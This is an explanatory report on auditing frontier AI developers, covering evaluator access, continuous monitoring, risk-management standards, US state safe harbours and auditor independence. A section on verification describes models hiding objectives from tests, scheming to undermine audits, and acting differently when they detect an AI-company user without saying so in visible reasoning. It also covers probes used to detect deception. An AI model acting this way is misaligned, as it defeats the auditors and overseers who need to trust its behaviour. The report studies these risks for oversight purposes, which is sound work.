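### Inspecting secrets safely

An auditor who can see everything, including material too sensitive to publish, is also a security risk. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

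Brundage and colleagues favour similar precautions, many borrowed from company takeovers, in which buyers routinely study a rival's secrets before the deal closes. Auditors can work on monitored laptops or on the company's premises. The company can also divide sensitive material among several auditors so that no single auditor could leak all of it. The lead auditor then has to make sure that dividing the material doesn't cause the auditors to miss a problem.

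Technology can reduce how much the developer and auditor need to trust each other. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot inspect. The developer loads its model, the auditor loads private test questions, and the enclave releases only the results that both agreed in advance to share. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to answer them. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs would go further by letting a company prove a statement about its model mathematically without revealing anything else about it, but they need too much computing power for routine use on large models.

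An audit doesn't help if the company can withhold what matters. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that a million documents are as useless as none if nobody explains them: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." Chiodo also objects to Anthropic's right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from published findings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has ruled out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but readers cannot check what was redacted. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting an arbitrator settle disputes over redactions and having the auditor attest that the public summary is fair. They would also let auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good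 reason.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Even employee-level access would not meet AAL-3, under which the auditor can examine any decision and must be funded by someone other than the developer.

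### Continuous monitoring

If an auditor visits once a year, a change made at a random time goes unexamined for six months on average. Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a developer's work as often as its rate of change requires. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would monitor what changes fastest, such as filter settings and the model's behaviour towards customers.

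The audit's conclusion would then list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings. If the company raised the filter limit from 0.5 to 0.8, the monitoring software would flag the change and suspend the conclusion until someone had reviewed it. A hospital would learn that the assurance had lapsed instead of relying on an outdated report.

Nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a review. An auditor who reviews every small update will never finish, but reviewing only new models would miss a change to a filter. Monitoring also detects only what its sensors cover. An employee who carries the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick may leave no trace in the software logs.

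### The developers' narrower account

Frontier developers describe outside assessment in much more modest terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out practices that the forum's members, all frontier developers, use or have considered. Members bring in outsiders "where appropriate" for three purposes.

An outside assessor may check the developer's work. If a model falls just short of a danger threshold, the assessor might rerun those tests, or check that a biology test measures the ability to build a weapon and not just textbook knowledge. The assessor may also test the developer's conclusions by different methods, including attacks on the safeguards. Or the assessor may supply expertise the developer lacks, as when a biosecurity specialist helps design an internal test. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, this last role looks more like first-party review, because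 the developer controls the work.

The forum would give assessors only the information they need, and would protect model weights and training data. Its report explicitly excludes broader auditing. An assessor working on these terms could test the claim about cyberattack requests well, perhaps better than a general auditor, but would have no right to ask about the unfiltered research model unless the developer had included it in the assignment.

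Deciding case by case makes sense because full replication is expensive, models can give different answers to the same question, and a weak model may not justify months of work. The forum also acknowledges that a document review examines what the developer intended, which may differ from what it built. The arrangement suits a developer that wants to improve its tests, but it is less useful to a hospital or an investor, who can't tell which assessments the developer chose not to commission.

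### Cost, feasibility and scope

Audit fees matter more to a small company that has just reached the frontier than to the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to take part, because otherwise careful companies would pay for audits while less careful rivals avoided the expense. Skilled people may be harder to find than money. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Brundage and colleagues propose drawing on academics and specialist subcontractors and automating routine checks, though they expect the growing stakes to offset some of the savings.

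A more basic objection is that testing may be unable to verify some safety claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, consider the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals such objectives during tests gives the same answers as a model without them. If both would pass every test, passing does not help the auditor distinguish them, however many tests are run. The calculation that 3,000 clean tests can support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 does not apply here, because it assumes the system behaves the same way in tests and in use.

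This assumption already shows signs of weakening. Krywko describes an experiment in which the research group Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks from users with different stated identities. The models tended to answer more cautiously when they took the user for an AI company employee. The differences were small on average, but newer models no longer mentioned in their visible reasoning that they had recognised the user, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

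Seth and Sankarapu recommend looking inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier applied to the model's internal activity. In one set of experiments they cite, such probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The researchers already knew which answers were deceptive, which an auditor would not. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are not yet mature enough to be conclusive, and that ordinary tests are often adequate for narrower claims.

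The four levels partly address this objection, since auditors use model internals from AAL-2 upwards. However, much of what AAL-3 and AAL-4 add is protection against a company that lies, and a model can deceive an honest company as well as its auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AI was at least a few months from scheming skilfully enough to undermine an audit, and that minimum has now passed. An audit can give good evidence about the share of dangerous requests that filters block, but at present no level can show that a model has no hidden objectives.

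By its own account, the proposal deals mainly with developers that keep their model weights private, and it largely assumes Western conditions.

In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, written for the audit firm BABL AI, Brown (2026) argues that accountants settled long ago how to define independence, evidence and levels of assurance, and that AI specialists waste effort when they reinvent them. In Brown's view, the field lacks criteria for how an AI system should behave.

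The assurance levels add detail that the accountants' two lack, since "reasonable assurance" does not specifically require an auditor to count chips or check that a filter setting has stayed the same. But Brown is right about the criteria, and Brundage and colleagues agree that none for frontier AI are both widely accepted and detailed enough. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the paper as only a vision and calls AEF-1, an early standard for outside evaluators, a "bronze standard". Until better criteria exist, even an auditor with complete access to a developer may have to decide alone what level of safety is sufficient.

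## Which risk-management standards count as established?

Companies often tell customers and investors that they follow an established standard for managing AI risks. An auditor may want to use that standard as criteria, but a document can be famous without containing anything an auditor could check. "Established" has no official definition here. Five tests cover most of what a buyer, a court or an investor might want from the word:

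- A recognised body issued the standard, such as a government agency or an international standards organisation. Newer private schemes have a weaker claim, among them AIUC-1, a standard linked to insurance.
- It contains requirements an auditor can check. A company can fail a requirement to keep test records for a year, but nobody can fail advice to "consider" testing.
- Certifiers can get accreditation for it.
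- The law gives it some effect, for example by making it easier for a company that follows it to show compliance.
- There is evidence that following it improves outcomes, such as fewer missed illnesses or fewer stolen models.

No AI standard passes all five yet.

### The NIST framework

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* calls the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), "the only generally recognized AI risk management framework". The framework is voluntary, and it easily passes the test of a recognised issuer because NIST is a federal agency.

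The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "Map" covers where and how people will use a system, "Measure" covers testing, and "Manage" covers deciding which risks to deal with first. Each function lists outcomes, such as showing that a system is valid and reliable. An auditor could ask the developer of the triage tool how it had shown this. But the framework sets no limit on how many critically ill patients a tool may miss, and companies can choose which outcomes to pursue, so two companies could both truthfully claim to follow it after doing very different amounts of work. NIST offers no certificate for the framework.

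An auditor can still use it if the company first writes down which outcomes it has adopted and what would count as achieving each one. The auditor then checks the company against its own list, so readers of the audit need to see that list.

NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It is unclear what will happen to the material on harmful bias, the management of which is one of version 1.0's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. That would matter to an employer buying a hiring tool. Until NIST publishes the new version, anyone who claims to follow "the NIST framework" should specify the version number.

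### ISO/IEC 42001 and its companions

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work. It does not cover how a product performs. As *LAAF* (2026) explains, it shares a template with ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used information security standard, and companies can combine the two fairly easily.

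The logistics company TVS SCS UK did this when it introduced an AI assistant. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how the company compared the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 with its existing security system, reused its data and cybersecurity procedures, and added an internal audit programme and measures of the assistant's performance. The company chose those measures itself. The standard required it to monitor the assistant but set no minimum score.

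Unlike NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 has accredited certifiers. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a certificate typically lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit every year.

ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, is easy to confuse with it because their names and subjects are similar. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) points out that ISO/IEC 23894 is only guidance, so no company can get a certificate for it. The same is true of ISO/IEC 42005, a method for assessing how an AI system affects people and society. Both may still help a company do better work.

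### European harmonised standards

In the EU, a standard can acquire legal force that the NIST and ISO documents lack. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity").

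Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe this as a shift in the burden of evidence. A company that follows a cited standard must still comply with the law, but it can point to a method that the Commission has already reviewed instead of having to defend its own in detail.

The European Commission first names the legal provisions that need a standard. A joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC writes a draft, and national standards bodies comment on it in an "enquiry" and then normally hold a formal vote. An annex links the standard's requirements to the provisions of the law, and independent consultants check those links. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the substance of the standard before deciding whether to cite it.

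The first AI Act standard to complete this process and gain legal force is EN 18286, which is also a management-system standard, covering quality management. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and incidents. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it a harmonised standard in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026, after the Commission had published its decision in the Official Journal.

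The standards closer to the product are at an earlier stage. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), were both drafts out for comment in May 2026. An auditor can borrow ideas from a draft, but a provider that follows one gets no presumption of conformity, and the text may still change.

These delays are one reason the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk requirements. They also told the Commission to request further standards that cover the AI Act and existing product laws together, which would help the maker of an AI medical device avoid proving similar things twice.

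CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that AI standards could skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, with any comments held over for the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary. It saves time, but the first edition of a standard may contain faults that national experts have already pointed out.

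The speed matters more because private organisations are writing text that will help decide who complies with the law. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the process was, and called for improvements in November 2026 (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

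### The EU code and developers' own frameworks

The high-risk standards do not cover the company that trains the language model inside the triage tool. Such companies can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission has endorsed. Parts of it are specific enough to audit. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, which covers who manages the most serious risks. Under this commitment, a developer must assign responsibility for overseeing those risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring risk management, and providing assurance that it is effective. The developer must also describe these arrangements in the Safety and Security Framework that the code requires.

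An auditor could ask for the names, budgets and reporting lines. It would be harder to judge whether the developer has provided "appropriate" resources or promoted a "healthy risk culture", as Commitment 8 also requires. The report shows this difficulty, since it uses legal analysis and practice in other safety-critical industries to interpret one commitment. Its checklist for assigning responsibilities may be more useful to an auditor than the commitment's wording.

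The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. The European Parliament and Council state that such codes give no presumption of conformity, although a developer can use a code to show how it complies if the authorities have assessed that code as adequate.

A frontier AI framework is a document in which a developer publishes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. It does not count as coming from a recognised issuer, because the company under audit wrote it. But it may contain the most specific commitments available, such as running a particular test before release or protecting model weights in a particular way, and an auditor can check whether the company kept them. The Transparency Coalition reports that a new Illinois law requires frontier developers to publish a framework, implement it and update it every year.

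Auditing a company against its own promises can reward it for promising little. A developer that makes 50 demanding commitments and breaks two will get a worse report than one that makes five easy commitments and keeps them all. A company could also avoid a reported breach by updating its framework. Suppose the framework forbids release if a model scores above 20% on a test of dangerous biology skills, the model scores 25%, and the company raises the limit to 30%. An audit against the new version would find no breach. The auditor should therefore use the version in force when the company got the test result, and report the change.

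| Document | Recognised issuer | Requirements an auditor can check | Accredited certification | Effect in law | Evidence of better outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Yes | Partly; no pass marks | No | Mostly voluntary; Texas names its generative AI profile | Not shown |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | Yes, for processes | Yes | No presumption in the EU; may support a defence in Texas | Not shown |
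| ISO/IEC 23894 | Yes | No, guidance only | No | May support a defence in Texas | Not shown |
| EN 18286 | Yes | Yes, for processes | Notified bodies assess quality systems where the Act requires outside assessment | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 | Too new |
| AI Act standards on risk management and logging | Yes | Still drafts in May 2026 | No | None until cited | Too new |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Partly | No | Can help show compliance; no presumption | Not shown |
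| Frontier AI frameworks | No | Varies by company | No | Some US states require publication | Not shown |

By these tests, ISO/IEC 42001 is the most established standard for a company that wants a certificate, and EN 18286 is the most established for a company that must comply with the AI Act. Both cover the organisation, not how well its product works.

### One requirement, as a certifier sees it

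Clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to plan how it will deal with AI risks. It must set criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, then estimate how likely each risk is and how it would affect the organisation, individuals and society. It must compare these estimates with its criteria and decide which risks to treat first. Repeating the process should give consistent results, and the organisation has to keep records.

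Suppose the developer of the triage tool rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiplies the two numbers, and accepts any risk that scores 10 or less. It rates a missed critical illness 5 for severity and 2 for likelihood, so the score is 10 and the developer accepts the risk.

A certifier would read the written method and check that the entry has a date and an owner. They would ask how staff chose the rating of 2 and whether staff rated other risks on the same scale. They would check that the developer repeats the assessment at planned intervals and after significant changes. If nobody can give a basis for the rating, or if the developer skipped the assessment before a major update, the certifier would record a nonconformity (a documented failure to meet a requirement).

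The certifier would not run the tool on patients' records. If such a test had shown that the likelihood should be 4, the true score would be 20, twice the developer's limit of 10, and the developer could still hold a valid certificate. Under the standard, each developer chooses its own limit, so a competitor that accepted every risk up to 20 could hold the same certificate.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that a certificate shows that an organisation has a documented and audited process, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. It adds that ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, says the same. The certificate also covers only the part of the organisation named in its scope, which may not include the team that built the product on sale. A developer that updates its model every month will release about 36 versions during a three-year certificate,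 while the certifier may visit only once a year.

*CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes keeping the certifier's verdict and adding a separate diagnosis of the system. The method starts with a requirement of ISO/IEC 42001 and the evidence for it, then examines what that evidence shows about the system's security in use. Its test case is the 2023 incident in which a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian already hit by another car. The incident happened two months before ISO published the standard, so it is not an example of a certified company failing. It does illustrate that a review of management procedures could leave out much of what an auditor would need to know about a vehicle's sensors and software.

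The certificate still has some value, because a developer that has never listed its risks, or cannot say who approved a release, would have trouble getting it. A hospital should treat the certificate as evidence that somebody is managing the risks, and ask separately for test results.

### Can a standard fix more than the process?

Defenders of process standards reply that a standard can only specify a process while the technology keeps changing. A test written for one generation of models may be useless for the next, but a duty to identify risks, test for them and keep records should still apply.

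Bisconti and Galisai give several reasons to take this seriously. The same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so two laboratories may get different results. Benchmarks often reward pattern matching rather than skills that transfer to new cases. Developers update models frequently, and fully retesting them each time could be prohibitively expensive. A general standard also cannot set one error limit for every industry, since a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be dangerous in medical diagnosis.

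The last of these reasons shows only that a single limit cannot suit everyone. Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards define the methods and the evidence, and that separate standards for each sector set the thresholds. A standard for clinical tools could require a triage system to detect a minimum share of critically ill patients, wrongly flag no more than a set share of the others, and give well-calibrated scores for different groups of patients. None of these requirements depends on how the software works, just as the four-fifths benchmark for hiring applies equally well to a paper test and a neural network.

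A standard can also handle variation between runs, though the rules for it are tedious to write. Bisconti and Galisai suggest defining reproducibility as stable measurements instead of identical outputs. Suppose five runs of the triage tool catch 93%, 94%, 95%, 96% and 97% of critically ill patients. The average is 95%, but the worst run is two points lower. A standard with a 95% minimum would have to specify whether the average or the worst run counts, how many runs to do, and how much the conditions should vary between them.

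Assessors already have at least one detailed method for examining individual systems. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with the AI Assessment Catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, a long questionnaire for assessing a system's technical properties step by step. The catalogue is not a formal standard, and Fraunhofer finished it before the EU finalised the AI Act's text.

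The reply is much stronger for frontier models. Emergency doctors broadly know what a missed illness looks like and can argue about an acceptable rate, but nobody has comparable experience of a model helping someone build a weapon. A limit set today might also be based on the wrong measure in a year. Process requirements make sense for these models for now, as long as nobody presents them as proof that a model is safe.

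### Safe harbours in US states

Several US states have tried to give companies a legal reason to follow a standard by offering a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the best-known example. Under the Act, a company that used AI for important decisions could demonstrate reasonable care by running a risk-management programme consistent with NIST's framework (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

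That route no longer exists. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original duties took effect. The new law drops the requirements for risk management and impact assessments. It instead requires companies to notify people when automated tools materially influence such decisions, explain unfavourable results, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. It is due to apply from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. Companies that adopted NIST's framework only for protection in Colorado no longer have a legal reason to use it.

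Texas's *Business and Commerce Code* has had a safe harbour in force since 1 January 2026. A court may not find a company liable for a violation that the company discovers through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. This protection is narrower than many summaries suggest, because following a framework does not protect a company that has not discovered the violation. A company that discovers a violation through testing or a complaint is protected even if it follows no framework.

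The defence covers little that would worry a hospital. Most of the law's prohibitions depend on intent, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm. A triage tool that carelessly misses sick patients does not break those rules, so its developer does not need the defence. An internal review also seems unlikely to reveal unlawful intent that the company didn't already know about, except perhaps an employee's. The attorney general must give any company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, which further weakens the incentive to qualify for the defence.

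The defence can be valuable where it applies, since penalties for a violation that the company cannot correct range from $80,000 to $200,000. The law does not define "substantially complies" or list the other recognised frameworks, though ISO/IEC 42001 is an obvious candidate. An outside audit could give a defendant better evidence of compliance than its own claims, but the law does not require one.

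### Duties to describe

Other laws require a company to explain how it uses standards, without requiring it to follow any particular one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing their approach to incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices. The AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to list in their technical file the harmonised standards they applied or, if they applied none, to describe in detail how else they met the Act's requirements.

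Such duties give an auditor a specific claim to verify. If a developer states that it follows NIST's framework when it tests for misuse, the auditor can ask which outcomes it adopted and look for the test records. The description could be accurate and the programme still weak, but a customer or an investor could then see the weakness. California has also started a process for writing standards for auditors.

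### Adoption and results

Recent comparisons of these documents mostly show that they serve different purposes. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* compares ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the AI Act in order to combine them into one scheme. It finds that ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes but leaves context, contracts or the law to define which risks are unacceptable. A company can therefore reuse much of the same paperwork for all three, but it still needs a source for its risk limits. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system will probably have done much of the work for the European standards, but it does not gain the presumption of conformity.

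Comparing the texts cannot show whether any of them prevents harm. *LAAF* describes the evidence on adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 as thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. The first three-year certificates will expire in 2027.

Even if certified companies had half as many serious incidents as others, that would not show that certification reduced incidents, because careful companies might be more likely to seek it. Researchers could learn more by following companies that applied at the same time but waited different lengths of time for a certifier. They would also need to measure the products directly, for example by counting the critically ill patients a triage tool missed before and after its developer obtained the certificate.

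## Who may audit, and what keeps an auditor independent?

In most places, anyone can offer to audit an AI system, because few laws yet require AI auditors to register or hold a licence. Buyers and investors therefore have to judge the auditor as well as the audit. An auditor needs the skill to find problems and the independence to report them. Qualifications and past work give some idea of skill. Independence is harder to judge, because every auditor claims it, but an outsider can check the answers to six questions about it.

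| Question | What to look at | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | How the appointment came about | The developer approached several auditors and picked the most lenient |
| Who pays? | The contract and the auditor's accounts | One developer supplies much of the auditor's income, or part of the fee depends on the result |
| Who sets the scope? | The first audit plan and later changes to it | The developer removed a model or a topic |
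| Who controls publication? | Clauses on confidentiality and redaction | The developer can block or delay the report |
| Who can dismiss the auditor? | The termination clause, and why earlier auditors left | The developer can end the contract without giving a public reason |
| Where do staff go next? | Employment histories and rules on job offers | The lead auditor joins the developer soon after the audit |

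One weak safeguard does not prove that the auditor was biased, but it can make several strong ones ineffective. If a lottery picks the auditor but the developer can suppress the report, readers will still see only the favourable results.

### What a lenient auditor stands to gain

Under the auditee-pays model, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Suppose an auditor makes $200,000 a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years if the developer stays satisfied. An honest but damaging report would then cost the auditor $2 million in profit.

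A penalty for false reports can outweigh that loss, but only if someone is likely to catch them. If an inspector rechecks 20% of audits and spots every false one, the penalty has to exceed $10 million before honest reporting is more profitable. If the inspector rechecks only 2%, it has to exceed $100 million, far more than a small firm could pay. Most auditors also care about the truth and their reputation, so the calculation exaggerates the temptation to report falsely. But it still shows why removing the reward may work better than raising the penalty. For example, if a lottery assigns each auditor for a single year, the auditor has no ten-year contract to lose.

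### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from factories in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment the researchers ran with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants in the state with high potential to pollute had had to submit a yearly environmental audit from a firm they hired and paid.

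The rules required audit teams to have relevant science degrees and renew their certification every two years. They could lose it for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

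The experiment included all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Payment from a central pool.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
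- **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges re-check a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes, meaning that the auditor reported a level within the legal limit but the re-check found one above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, false passes were 80% less common.

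Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. The new rules therefore changed how the same firms reported, rather than only attracting more honest firms.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own network, gives the reduction as 28%. The drop came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This is probably because more truthful audits changed behaviour mainly where they could lead to a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases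 where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit.

The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on the auditors. Part of the estimated effect on pollution comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. The experiment also tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody rechecked the work, an auditor could take a higher fee without doing a better job, and re-checks alone would leave plants free to choose a lenient firm.

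Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment across the state. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditor nor the regulator influences the choice, and the plant pays a fixed fee. Two years was too short to show whether auditors and re-checkers would eventually collude.

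### What transfers to AI

Re-checks worked in Gujarat because pollution is easy to measure twice. A second team could sample the same outlet about ten days later with the same equipment and compare both readings with a legal limit.

A second team can check some claims about AI in nearly the same way. Suppose an auditor reports that a developer's filters blocked 97% of 1,000 dangerous requests. The second team tries 300 similar requests on the same version, and the filters block only 88%. Chance would almost never produce a gap that wide. But the two sets of requests have to be equally difficult, since more skilled attackers could get the lower figure even if the auditor was honest. The second team should also use ordinary customer accounts so that the developer cannot prepare for the test.

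Many important claims about frontier developers cannot be checked by repeating a measurement. Two interviewers may form different impressions of a company's safety culture, with no correct answer to compare them against. No test can currently settle whether a model has hidden objectives. A bonus for accuracy on such claims would only reward the auditor for agreeing with the second team that repeats the audit.

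Random assignment is also harder with few auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms took part in some way. If only three firms in the world can audit a frontier developer, the developer will still get its favourite in one lottery out of three. Each new auditor also needs months to learn how the company works and adds to the number of outsiders who know its secrets. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. A single term of perhaps three years would preserve much of the benefit if the developer could neither shorten nor renew it.

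Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most basic frontier AI audit costs $300,000, so anyone offered one for $30,000 has reason to ask what work it would leave out.

### Financial auditing after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned large consulting fees from Enron in addition to the fee for the audit. The U.S. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricts what else an auditor may do for a client but still lets the client pay the auditor.

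The Act bars auditors of public companies from selling those clients several other services, including valuations and the design of financial information systems. As FindLaw's *Corporate Governance Redefined* explains, the audit committee of the company's board must approve in advance any service the auditor provides. The partner in charge of an audit and the partner who reviews it must both hand it over after five years. A firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm during the previous year. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, wanted Congress to make companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not do so.

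The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can discipline them. It inspects firms with at least 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and publishes the results. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB's inspection report on Deloitte (2026) cautions that such a deficiency does not necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong. Inspectors mostly pick risky audits, so the share is probably higher than it would be across all audits.

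*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the combined deficiency rate at the four largest firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. The PCAOB also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits it inspected that year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). More than twenty years after Enron, investors still can't take it for granted that an audit rests on adequate evidence, even with official inspection.

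The sharp improvement at the largest firms may not be entirely real. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an essay on Columbia Law School's blog, estimates that the latest fall had a 1 in 14,000 chance of occurring at random. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%, not 8%. Ernst & Young, whose rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Another possibility, according to the essay, is that the board or the SEC removed findings after firms objected to drafts. The essay bases this partly on the uneven dates of the four reports, but calls the theory speculative because the process is confidential.

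The suspicion is easier to understand given how much the PCAOB depends on the SEC, which appoints its board and must approve its standards and budget. Since early 2025 the SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The PCAOB's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026 (King & Spalding, *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026*, 2025). The board has approved $350 million for 2027, which the SEC must still approve (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026).

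The PCAOB has also proposed dropping a rule that would make the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August 2026 it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. Its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, describes the new five-year plan as a return to the basics of rigorous auditing.

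Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also sees a loophole in the White House's auditing pledge and asks who will audit the AI auditors, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance. Given the PCAOB's recent history, such a body should probably have long, staggered board terms and an income that no single agency can cut.

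### Credit ratings

Companies that want to borrow from investors usually pay an agency to rate how likely they are to repay. The agency has a reason to rate them generously, because a disappointed company can take its business to another agency.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that point to this bias. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at the same rating agency that assessed bundles of debt called CDOs. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

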